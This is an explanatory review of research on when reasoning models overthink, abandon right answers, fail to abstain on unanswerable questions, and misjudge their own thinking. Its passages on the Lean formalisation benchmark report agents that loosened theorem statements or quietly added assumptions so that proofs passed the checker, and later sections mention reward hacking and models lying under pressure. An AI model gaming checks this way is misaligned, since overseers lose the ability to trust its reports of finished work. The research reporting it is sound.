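A simple way to shorten traces is to stop once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. In the invented trace, a rule that waits for two unchanged steps stops after step 2 with 41, before the model identifies the double counting. A rule that waits for five never applies, and the model finishes with 25. Neither rule returns the right answer, 33, because a model can repeat a wrong answer long enough to trigger the rule, or change a right one too soon.

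Caldarella and colleagues tried both waiting times on the image models:

| Unchanged steps before stopping | Accuracy | Average lines | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Five | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Two | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Early stopping shortened the reasoning traces by at least half, but accuracy fell by two to three points. The researchers suggest that it ended some traces before the model could recover from a wrong answer.

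The reported rise in harmful overthinking looks too large, however, so the fall in accuracy is the safer finding. Without early stopping, the models had a right answer at some point on 76.6% of questions (accuracy plus the harmful rate). A shortened trace cannot contain a right answer that was missing from the full one. If the rows describe the same traces, subtracting the second row's accuracy of 64.3% from 76.6% leaves a harmful rate of at most 12.3%.

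Training a model to reason less had a somewhat better result. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between answering directly and reasoning, wrote half as many lines as VL-Rethinker, a model trained to reflect, and was about equally accurate. It reached a right answer and then abandoned it on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. This harmful overthinking was about a quarter less common in DualMind-VLM, though the models differ in other ways too.

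### Making a model think for longer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, fixed the amount of reasoning in advance. If a model tried to finish too soon, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. At the token limit, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, which learned by imitating the full R1, and s1-32B, both open models that are now outdated. The AIME figures cover 60 problems from 2024 and 2025:

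| Token budget | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

Accuracy began to fall beyond about 12,000 tokens on AIME and 10,000 on GPQA, where it peaked at 55.6%. These declines are small: R1-32B lost 0.9 points on AIME, or about half a problem, and about five of the 198 questions on GPQA. The levelling off is much clearer than the declines. Raising the budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved R1-32B's AIME score by more than 25 points, and doubling it to 16,000 added about one.

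The best length also depended on difficulty. On a set of high-school competition problems, accuracy on the easiest problems peaked at around 1,500 tokens, while the hardest benefited from up to about 8,000. A fixed budget will therefore be too long or too short for many questions.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong, but the counts are inconsistent with their description. They say each count covers every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. Such a count can only shrink as the starting budget rises, yet the reported count grows from 31 to 83. Their reading of 80 sampled traces with these changes is more useful. In 67.5% of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. Only 12.5% looked like text that had degraded because the researchers forced the model to continue.

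Adding "Wait" might itself cause doubt, so they also examined 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without any forcing. Accuracy was 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for traces of 12,000 to 16,000. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, since harder problems also lead to longer traces.

### Fragile correctness

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, an informal analysis posted online in 2026, proposes the term "fragile correctness" for a state in which a model favours the right answer but may lose it by reasoning further. The researcher cut reasoning traces from Gemma 4 12B, a small open Google model, on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. On 179 of them (14.9%), the model favoured the right answer partway through its reasoning but finished with a wrong one. This happened on 12.2% of MMLU-Pro questions and 28.8% of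 GPQA questions.

A model that gives the right answer partway through its reasoning may only have guessed it. Suppose its reasoning is cut off at nine points on a question with four options, and it guesses at random each time. It would give the right answer at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.92), yet its final guess would be wrong 75% of the time. Real models change their answers much less than this, but even occasional changes will replace some right answers with wrong ones.

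When the researcher reran the 179 questions from the beginning, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 46.8% of them. This happened far less often on questions that it had originally finished correctly or had got wrong throughout, so whether the model abandons a right answer depends on the question. The researcher acknowledges that difficulty alone may explain this, because a hard question makes a model both change its answer and get it wrong.

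On about a quarter of the 179 questions (roughly 45, or just under 4% of the full set), the model again lost a right answer in the rerun, this time after giving it a probability above 0.9. These cases are harder to dismiss, because a model choosing at random between options would seldom be so confident.

But an overconfident model could give one option a probability of 0.9, then switch to another with equal confidence, and one of the two would sometimes be right. Ruling this out requires knowing how often the model switched from a confident wrong answer to the right one. If it did so as often as it switched from a confident right answer to a wrong one, stopping at the first confident answer would not improve accuracy.

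A reader suggested keeping the trace fixed up to the right answer and sampling many continuations from there. The researcher replied that this would not rule out guessing either. Starting from every confident answer, right or wrong, would be more informative because it would show whether further reasoning raises or lowers accuracy on average. The researcher also trained probes to predict when the model was about to abandon a right answer and stop it first, but the best probe raised accuracy on the affected questions by only 5.2%.

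### Falling scores at the highest effort

Inverse scaling is when performance falls as a model gets more of something that normally helps, which here is thinking time. It sometimes appears in the published scores of leading models. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026 and has since replaced, scored highest on the programming test FrontierCode at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score declined above high effort.

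Anthropic attributes the decline to unrequested edits, such as tidying up nearby code, which the test's grader penalises. A short instruction to stay within the task restored most of the lost performance. The extra effort therefore made the model go beyond what the job required, but did not generally make it abandon a correct repair.

On FrontierBench, which has 74 harder technical tasks, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at extra-high and 43% at maximum. Anthropic considers the difference between extra-high and maximum to be noise. On several other tests, Opus 5 did best at maximum effort. For example, it scored 24% at medium effort and 26% at maximum on AutomationBench, which simulates business workflows.

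Other Claude models did worse on some tests at higher effort. *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* points out that Opus 4.8 did worse on SWE-Bench Pro at maximum than at extra-high effort, and that Mythos 5 did worse on a web-research test at high than at medium. Anthropic corrected its documentation for Claude Fable 5 to report that the model did best at running a simulated vending-machine business at high effort, not maximum. Some of these declines may be due to chance, like the reversals in Sun and colleagues' repeated runs.

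Anthropic tracks how often a model commits to an answer in training and then changes its mind at least ten times. This never exceeded 4% of sampled transcripts in the later stages of Opus 5's training, compared with more than 10% early in the same stages for Opus 4.8. In one transcript, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before committing to one. Stopping sooner would have saved a lot of text, but it would not have helped determine which answer the question's author intended.

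### CaveBench

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CaveBench*, tested models on a kind of detective work in physics. A model sees seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a moving vehicle with a pendulum and a balloon, and has to infer what someone outside did at each of six steps. It gets credit only if all six are right. The researchers ran two models from 2026 on the same 200 problems at three effort settings:

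| Model | Effort | All six steps right | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 59.5% | 472 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 67.0% | 1,218 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 74.0% | 3,287 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 15.5% | 1,786 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 21.5% | 5,280 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 8.0% | 5,773 |

OpenAI's model kept improving as effort increased, while Google's model improved at first and then fell below its starting point. Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort may make a model notice more details in the images without helping it interpret them correctly.

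A token limit is a simpler explanation for Gemini's decline. The researchers capped its output at 6,144 tokens, and its responses at high effort averaged 5,870, so many of them probably reached the cap. When a response contained no usable answer, the researchers allowed one short follow-up at low effort, but this helped on only a few problems. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed well below its cap of 8,192 tokens. Its score on one apparatus fell from 70% to 50%, but each apparatus had only ten problems, so the drop amounts to two problems.

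### Gains and losses compared

The figures from Caldarella and colleagues make it possible to set lost answers against gained ones. The forced answer before the first line shows how many questions a model gets right without reasoning. Subtracting that share from the accuracy with ideal stopping gives the share that first became right during the reasoning, and the harmful rate gives the share lost by the end. The first four rows are tests in text and the last three use images:

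| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Became right | Lost by the end | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | +40.9 | −22.1 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | +66.7 | −33.3 | 58.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | +47.4 | −20.3 | 64.4% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | +61.1 | −33.3 | 38.9% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2% | +42.3 | −15.7 | 52.8% |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 62.7% | +14.0 | −13.7 | 63.0% |
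| ThinkLite-VL, VMCBench | 75.7% | +8.6 | −9.2 | 75.1% |

On the hard text problems and on MathVerse's math problems with diagrams, reasoning gained about two right answers for each one it lost. On the general image questions in the last two rows, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the models would have done about as well without reasoning. Lucky guesses that the model later drops add equally to both columns, so they inflate the gains and losses but don't change the difference between them.

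For leading models, the published scores show only the difference in score between effort settings. Scores rise substantially from low to high effort, by 14.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol on CaveBench and 14 points for Opus 5 on FrontierBench. Near the top settings, the difference is often too small to distinguish from zero.

Better stopping could recover at most the answers in the table's column of lost answers. To recover them all, a model would have to tell its right answers from its wrong ones as it worked.

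## Does a model recognise when more thought will not help?

Better stopping can save a right answer only if the model reaches one. On some tasks it never will, because the question has no answer, the problem is too hard for the model, or the model needs something that thought can't supply, such as a fact from the user or the output of a program. More reasoning won't help in any of these cases, but the best response differs. The model should say that the question has no answer, say that it can't solve the problem, or get what it needs by asking the user or using a tool. Unanswerable questions are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can make one by deleting a fact from an ordinary problem.

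### Problems with a missing fact

"What is the value of a?" has no answer if the question contains no information about a. DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on it, then answered 2. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built 990 questions with the same kind of flaw. If *F*(*P*, *Q*) is the set of answers to a question *Q* that follow from the premises *P*, then deleting the premise *Pᵢ* creates a missing-premise problem when

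$$|F(P,Q)|=1\quad\text{and}\quad |F(P\setminus\{P_i\},Q)|\neq 1$$

The complete problem has exactly one answer, and the damaged one has none or several.

Fifty of the questions were formulas with undefined variables. Another 300 joined the story from one elementary problem to the question from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils "she" has. For the other 640, the researchers deleted a necessary fact from a school or competition problem. GPT-4o then judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. These are the results on the school problems:

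| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, fact missing | Abstained when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

All six models are long out of date. When a fact was missing, the first two, which are ordinary models, wrote slightly less, while the four reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much. Three of the reasoning models also abstained far less often than the ordinary models. At 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek-R1's average response would take 65 seconds, though one line asking for the missing number would have been enough.

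DeepSeek-R1 usually noticed the flaw. GPT-4o checked R1's traces paragraph by paragraph for any doubt that the problem was solvable, and found some in 95.5% of them, on average in the second paragraph. Yet the traces ran to about 54 paragraphs. This looks like monitoring without control, but the early doubt is weaker evidence of monitoring if the model also often doubts sound problems, and these counts cover only damaged ones.

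The results for o1 show that reasoning need not make a model worse at recognising when more thought will not help. On competition problems with missing information, where the gap is harder to spot, o1 abstained 30.8% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%. But Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small non-reasoning model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formula questions was enough to make it write longer responses and abstain less on school problems.

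### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked necessary facts, while others had false premises, asked about matters of opinion, were unclear, had no known answer, or concerned events too recent for the training data. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A response counted as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, asked for clarification or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

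The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate on answerable questions. Giving one of them, s1.1, more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but it abstained no more often on one set of damaged mathematics problems and less often on another. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

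One of the two reasoning models is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so imitation may explain part of its result. Tülu 3, an open model, provides better evidence about reinforcement learning because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. It abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as one would expect if a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

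Kirichenko and colleagues also found more doubt in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. But when they counted doubt in the trace as abstention, a larger share of the abstentions were on questions the model should have answered, especially for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A program that stopped a model at its first doubt would therefore reject some answerable questions. This also weakens the inference from DeepSeek-R1's second paragraph, because a model that doubts nearly every question will also doubt the ones it should decline to answer.

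A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, without making them noticeably more likely to abstain wrongly. The researchers consider the prompt a practical aid that does not enable models to reason about uncertainty. But the result suggests that the models could already tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, since the prompt would hardly have worked otherwise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

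### Reasoning towards an answer that does not exist

Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct judgement that nobody knows the answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) argues that when a thinker can't tell how reliable its evidence is, it should stop after a few good clues, because further inferences make it more confident without making it more accurate.

To test this, Bogdan gave seven models 31 questions classed as indeterminate and 14 control questions with definite answers, such as multiplications and dice probabilities. Twenty of the indeterminate questions were long-range forecasts, and most of the rest concerned invented people, places or terms. Each one offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that option counted as correct. Every model answered every question five times under each of five instructions:

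| Instruction | Correct on indeterminate questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step, with no set length | 62.1% |

On the control questions, accuracy was 83.7% with direct answers and, on average, less than two points lower with reasoning. So reasoning reduced accuracy mainly on questions where the model should have abstained.

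Whether a model reasoned at all mattered much more than how long it reasoned. The first three steps account for 10.6 of the 15 points lost, and going from three to fifteen steps removed only about two more. The last row does not necessarily represent the longest reasoning, because responses without a set length averaged about seven steps in a pilot with a small Mistral model. On one pilot question, about five companies and an unpredictable regulator, that model always chose "cannot be determined" when it answered directly and never chose it when it had to reason.

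The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Three Qwen models did clearly worse with it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appeared to do worse, but neither result is conclusive on its own. The smallest model, Phi-3.5, did better with reasoning.

The answer key is also open to dispute. Someone forced to choose between "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined" about an event in 2030 might reasonably pick the likelier outcome, and reasoning about the odds would encourage that. One pilot question defined a made-up object, a "fnobel", as a sequence in which

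$$a_{k+1}\le a_k\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

and asked whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is one. Bogdan treats "cannot be determined" as the insight that longer reasoning brought out. But the sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" looks like the better answer. The control questions show that reasoning did not harm accuracy in general. They can't show whether it made the models forget that a question was open or just made them more willing to commit to a best guess.

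Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments on unanswerable questions. The results are evidence about how earlier training affected abstention, but today's leading models may behave differently.

### Puzzles past a certain size

A problem can have an answer that a model is unable to find. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study of models solving puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. According to Hu and colleagues, the models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles became more complex, but beyond a certain point they reasoned less, even though they had enough tokens left to continue.

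Critics objected that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The first objection is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi, where *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 moves for fifteen discs. At ten tokens per move, listing that solution would take more than 300,000 tokens, well beyond what models of the time could write in one response.

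Output limits make failure on the largest puzzles unsurprising. Shorter traces might even reflect good judgement, since a model that can tell it won't finish ought to stop early. A model with good judgement would then explain that the list is too long and offer a program that prints it, rather than give an incomplete list as if it were the solution. Unsolvable puzzles can fairly test abstention, though not puzzle-solving, if the grader gives credit for saying that no solution exists.

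The shorter traces may not reflect any judgement about whether continuing was worthwhile. Hu and colleagues also describe research in which trace length often depended more on how closely a problem resembled the training data than on how much computation it required. A very large puzzle might get a short trace because the model had seen few long solutions to similar puzzles.

### Long failures in formal logic

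Newer models show the opposite pattern on a different task. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, translated a logic textbook into Lean, a language in which a computer can check definitions and proofs. They tested 17 models on 327 of its items. Each model received the text of a definition or theorem and the Lean code for everything it depended on, and had to write the Lean version. A program compared the result with a reference version.

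The best models passed only 20.3% of items. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, passed 17.6%, and its median failed attempt contained four to six times as much reasoning as its median successful one. If the means have the same ratio, about 96% of its reasoning went into failed attempts.

Differences in difficulty may explain part of this ratio. The gap appeared within every category the researchers examined, such as items with figures or about algorithms, but those categories control only roughly for difficulty.

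Two other results are stronger evidence that much of the thinking was wasted. Turning on extended thinking raised Opus 4.6's pass rate by less than a point, from 16.8% to 17.6%. Over three runs with thinking on, it passed at least once on only 22.6% of the items, so it failed all three times on more than three quarters of them. Extended thinking helped some other models, including GLM-5.2, which rose from 10.3% to 17.6%.

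Feng and colleagues conclude that more reasoning is not what these models need. That seems right for Opus 4.6, though their checker may reject a valid formalisation that differs too much from the reference. But this doesn't mean Opus 4.6 should have stopped as soon as an attempt ran longer than its usual successes. That cutoff would save many tokens, but it would also lose every late success, and we can't tell from the medians how many there are.

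### Problem 6

The best-known evidence that a model can recognise its own failure comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and reportedly recognised that it had not solved Problem 6. If the report is accurate, at least one reasoning model from 2025 could admit failure even when submitting a bad proof carried no penalty.

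A single case can refute the claim that training on hard problems always removes this ability, but it can't show how often the model would admit failure. It also doesn't show when the model recognised that it had failed. Recognising at the end that an attempt has failed makes a model more trustworthy but saves no computation. To save computation, the model would have to judge partway through that it was unlikely to succeed, as Opus 4.6 would have needed to do on most of the textbook.

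### A hard proof or a false statement?

It can be difficult for a model to distinguish an unsolvable problem from a hard one while working on it. Feng and colleagues encountered this difficulty while building their benchmark with agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The textbook has a rule for proving that a statement holds for every object by proving it for a single object, provided that object is arbitrary. The textbook states this condition at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out.

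Lean accepted the rule, because a rule can be well formed and still allow false conclusions. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule and was "unable to tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong". A human expert traced the theorem's dependencies and found the missing condition. In other cases, agents worked around a false statement instead of correcting it, and later agents built on those workarounds until people had to undo all of the dependent work.

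More attempts at the same proof could not have settled the matter, because failure would be expected under either explanation. So when a proof stalled, the researchers' system tried to prove the opposite. If the claim was that every object has some property, the system looked for an object without it. Finding one shows that the claim is false and that further attempts to prove it would be wasted. Finding none leaves the question open, but the search can at least produce evidence that the failed proofs could not.

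This suggests an alternative to asking a model whether it should give up. When the model stops making progress, it can look for a step whose result would show whether the problem is hard or impossible. For a school problem with a missing number, the model could try two different values. If both fit everything in the question but lead to different answers, the question is incomplete, and the model should ask for the missing number.

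### Handing the work to a program

On tasks that require exact bookkeeping, a tool can be far better than any amount of reasoning. Guo and colleagues, who found written reasoning unreliable on long permutation puzzles, also tested several kinds of help. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the 12 models solved between 17% and 42% by written reasoning. Encouraging them to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and telling them the length of the shortest solution added between 3.6 and 6.9. With a search program that solves such puzzles in under a tenth of a second, they solved between 76% and 94%.

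The program helped more on longer puzzles. By itself, GPT-4o solved 78% of 10-move puzzles and 34% of 30-move puzzles, while with the program it solved between 82% and 94% across the whole range. Using the program was better than reasoning alone at every length tested, though on short puzzles the gain may be too small to justify calling it.

The researchers supplied the right program, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would recognise that it needed one. A model that has to choose must estimate its own accuracy over many steps, find a suitable tool and use it correctly. Even with the program, the models failed on 6% to 24% of the puzzles, mostly because of formatting or copying mistakes.

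Tools don't help every model either. In the formalisation test, models could also work as agents that edited their file and ran Lean's compiler. Kimi K2.7's score rose from 16.1% without these tools to 20.3% with them, GPT-5.4's stayed at about 16%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 15.5% to 2.1%.

### Stopping too early

A model that gave up at the first difficulty would waste no effort on impossible problems, but it would miss many that it could solve. In the failed permutation traces that Guo and colleagues examined, the most common fault was losing track of the puzzle's state. But 21% of the traces ended too soon, compared with 11% that went round in circles.

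Agents can also stop because their work passes the only check they have. Without tools, Opus 4.6 wrote Lean code that compiled for 70.5% of the textbook items, and 16.8% of its answers matched the reference. With access to the compiler, 99.4% compiled but only 20.1% matched. The compiler helped the agent remove nearly all the errors a compiler can detect, but those don't include well-formed definitions that mean something different from the ones in the book. Some of these runs may have ended because they reached the 20-turn limit rather than because the agent considered the job done.

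The same problem arose while the researchers were building the benchmark. Agents sometimes stated a theorem so loosely that its proof became trivial, and others quietly added an assumption that made the theorem easier than the textbook version. In both cases Lean accepted the proof, and the task looked finished. The researchers catalogued 13 kinds of unfaithful work, all from changes they had accepted and later reversed. They also required a review against the original text whenever an agent reported resolving a theorem.

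Persistence is sometimes the right choice, even after many failures. When Opus 4.6 had to prove complete theorems from the textbook, it succeeded on 33.3% within 20 turns, and its success rate was still rising at that limit. An agent that gave up then would have abandoned some theorems it could probably have proved.

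## Do models that solve harder problems judge their own thinking better?

Stronger models will prove more theorems, but they may not get better at telling a hard proof from a hopeless one. The agents translating the logic textbook sometimes failed to tell the two apart. Whether stronger models improve at this depends on how the ability to solve problems is related to the ability to judge one's own thinking.

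Solving problems and judging one's own thinking may be separate abilities, as Herd believes. Training could then improve problem-solving for years while judgement lags. Or they may be one ability. A long proof requires noticing that a step is wrong or that an approach has stalled, so a model could hardly get better at long proofs without getting better at judging its work. A third possibility is that models learn judgement from feedback, one kind of task at a time. They would then judge well only on the kinds of tasks where training checked the outcome, however hard the problems they could solve.

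| Picture | As models solve harder problems | Where training did not check outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate abilities | Judgement improves slowly or not at all | No particular pattern |
| One ability | Judgement improves at about the same pace | Judgement is about as good as the model's problem-solving there |
| Judgement learned from feedback | Judgement improves on the kinds of task that training checked | Judgement stays poor |

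Mathematics and programming are poor tests for distinguishing the last two possibilities. Developers can check answers automatically in both fields, so better judgement there would be consistent with either possibility.

### Why better calibration can mislead

Comparing calibration across generations of models can be misleading, because calibration improves automatically as models get more answers right. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer on Humanity's Last Exam. If it gets 10% right, its confidence is 80 points too high. If a later model also assigns 90% to every answer but gets 61% right, about what Claude Fable 5.1 scored at maximum effort, its confidence is only 29 points too high. The calibration error has fallen by almost two thirds, but the later model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

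Better calibration on hard expert questions is therefore consistent with all three pictures. The M-ratio is a better guide because it adjusts for skill at the task. In the figures Liu and colleagues collected, it was no higher for leading models than for small open ones. This is only weak evidence that judgement lags behind skill, because confidence was measured in different ways.

In the planning experiment, GLM 5.1 chose problems much better in programming than on Humanity's Last Exam, which points towards feedback as the explanation. Developers can test millions of programs during training, while questions at the edge of expert knowledge are scarce. But under any of the three explanations, a model that barely understands a subject will struggle to tell which of its questions are easy.

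### Passing a question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) tests metacognition through models' decisions rather than their stated confidence. The idea came from experiments that let animals opt out of trials when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get the highest score for its team by either answering a hard question or passing it to an imaginary teammate. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier answers, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is.

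Suppose the model and the teammate each know half the answers, and which ones the teammate knows has nothing to do with which ones the model knows. A model that cannot judge itself scores 50% whatever it does. One with perfect judgement answers the half it knows and passes on the rest, and the teammate gets half of those, which makes 75%. If the model's accuracy is *a* and the teammate's is *b*, perfect judgement adds

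$$\text{gain}=a+(1-a)\,b-\max(a,b)$$

This gain shrinks as the model improves. With *a* at 95% and *b* at 50%, the gain is only 2.5 points, so a strong model's judgement can make much difference only on harder questions.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA's science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual questions. Claude Opus 4.1, a later and more capable model, did poorly, and its explanations for its choices often contradicted one another.

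A more sensitive measure is whether a model passed on the questions it had got wrong in an earlier test. Ackerman controlled for surface features such as topic and length, because a model could otherwise do well by recognising questions that look hard. Stronger and more recent models did better on this measure, as the one-ability picture predicts, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Ackerman also checked whether they passed on questions where those probabilities were spread over several options. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

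Some of the weakness came from habits unrelated to self-knowledge. OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering, and GPT-5, which Ackerman ran without reasoning, was the most biased. Models also misread almost 30% of the surface cues that predicted their decisions. For example, several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

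In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before. The prompt says that its answer was wrong, without showing it, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models change some answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared this with a neutral prompt, which says only that the response was lost:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{changes after "wrong"}-\text{changes after "lost"}}{100\%-\text{changes after "lost"}}$$

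A model that changes 30% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 65% after being told it was wrong has a lift of 0.5, about as high as any model got. Newer and larger models again tended to do better. But among the 12 models or modes with usable probabilities, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a rise on both question sets that random choice, implausible choices or added noise could not explain.

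GPT-4o Mini, a small, cheap model, passed these checks, while the much larger Grok 3 did not. That would be surprising if judgement simply improved with problem-solving ability. Ackerman suspects that something in OpenAI's training may have taught the skill, but training differed between companies in too many ways to identify the cause.

### Models as strangers to themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether newer models could predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, each with many different situations, to measure how often models did things such as abandoning a right answer when a user objected, or lying under pressure. They also asked every model to predict its own rate in each situation. Six models were small or medium-sized. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

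The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what the model did:

| What the predictor saw | Who the question was about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | A capable AI agent in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | A capable AI agent in general | 0.28 |
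| The exact test questions | Other models, each predicting itself, averaged | 0.35 |

A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. So the models were judging themselves by a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

Leading models were not measurably better than small ones at judging their own thinking. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the correlation for unaided self-reports was 0.02 higher for leading models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact questions in view, it was 0.36 for leading models and 0.32 for small ones. The researchers rightly treat this as a failure to detect an improvement, not as proof that there is none, because the interval includes a gain of 0.17, which would be large compared with the overall correlation of 0.04.

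Two of the four evaluations also contained little for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own with

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is zero when the other models predict the model's rates as well as the noise allows. It was about 0.04 for accuracy across academic subjects and 0.10 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

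Predicting scores on academic subjects comes closest to the judgements needed for allocating thought, since a model that knows where it tends to fail can work harder there. The same subjects are difficult for different models, so other models' actual scores predicted a model's scores very well, at 0.83. The model's own predictions reached 0.06 from a description and 0.43 when it was shown the exact questions. The models' main gap here was in ordinary knowledge about which questions are hard for AI, rather than private knowledge about themselves. They also predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

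### Why self-prediction and stopping may come apart

Leading models may still be better at knowing when to stop, because stopping requires judging one piece of work rather than knowing how often they do something across many conversations. Someone may have no idea how many times they usually reread an email before sending it, and still know that the one on the screen is ready.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a reason why models might be worse at predicting rates. A forward pass is the single run through the network that produces one token. A property of the current response can be present in that run, and training can connect it to what the model writes. But a tendency to give in to objections exists only in the network's weights, and no single forward pass contains its rate. This argument doesn't conflict with the finding that probes can detect correctness in models' activations, because those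 probes read information about the current answer.

Some of the tasks that models failed lie between the two. To predict how many tokens a solution will take, or to choose an effort setting from a description, a model must forecast work it has not begun. Failing at these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability to judge when to stop than failing to stop after a correct and well-checked answer.

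When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better only at the kind of prediction they had practised, as the feedback picture predicts. Models trained on rates did not get better at predicting from the exact questions, and models trained on single responses did not get better at describing their general tendencies. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so some of what they had learned described how they had behaved before it.

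The flat result across sizes is evidence against the one-ability picture only if that ability includes predicting behaviour. It does not distinguish the separate-abilities picture from the feedback picture. Blandfort and Pawar note that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so both pictures predict a flat result here.

### Tasks with and without a checkable result

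Evidence from inside AI companies covers current models and much longer work, but it measures judgement less directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

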